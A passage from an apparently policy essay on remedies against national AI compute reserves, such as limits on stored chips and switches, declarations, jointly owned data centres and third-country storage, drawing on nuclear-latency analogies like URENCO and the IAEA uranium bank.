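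### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to limit reserves. Companies need some spare chips, so the limits should probably target preparations that have no permitted use, such as spare high-speed switches or rehearsals for large training runs. Banning stored switches would have stopped the race between A and B at its first step. Limits would be less effective for staff and methods, which inspectors cannot easily count.

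A less costly measure would be for each party to declare its idle chips, spare network equipment and standby factories, and estimate how quickly it could restart. Any undeclared reserve would then be a violation, so monitors would no longer need to prove why a government had built it. Declarations would not lengthen anyone's breakout time, though, and their main drawback is that rivals could use an accurate list to decide what to match or attack.

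Joint facilities can make a country's capability less worrying to others without removing it. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom enrich uranium through a shared company, URENCO, and Ford writes that Germany's part causes little worry. Yet *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) names Germany and the Netherlands, along with Japan, as the countries best placed to benefit from nuclear latency. A jointly owned AI data centre would have the same limitation, because the host country could seize it.

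Countries would have less need for national reserves, and less reason to build their own data centres, if they could rely on foreign ones. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining. Those countries would also want protection against being cut off, like the bank of reactor-grade uranium that the IAEA keeps in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails. But generous terms might encourage some hedging. Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that countries can extract the most from Washington when they have a moderate amount of nuclear latency. By the same logic, a government might build a moderate reserve to win concessions for giving it up.

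Access to services would suit smaller countries better than the United States and China, which would keep large numbers of chips in any case. Those two could instead store their spare network equipment in a third country, under a rule that if either withdrew its share, the other would get its own back at the same time. Both would keep a way to restart, and each would learn of the other's withdrawal before any rewiring began.
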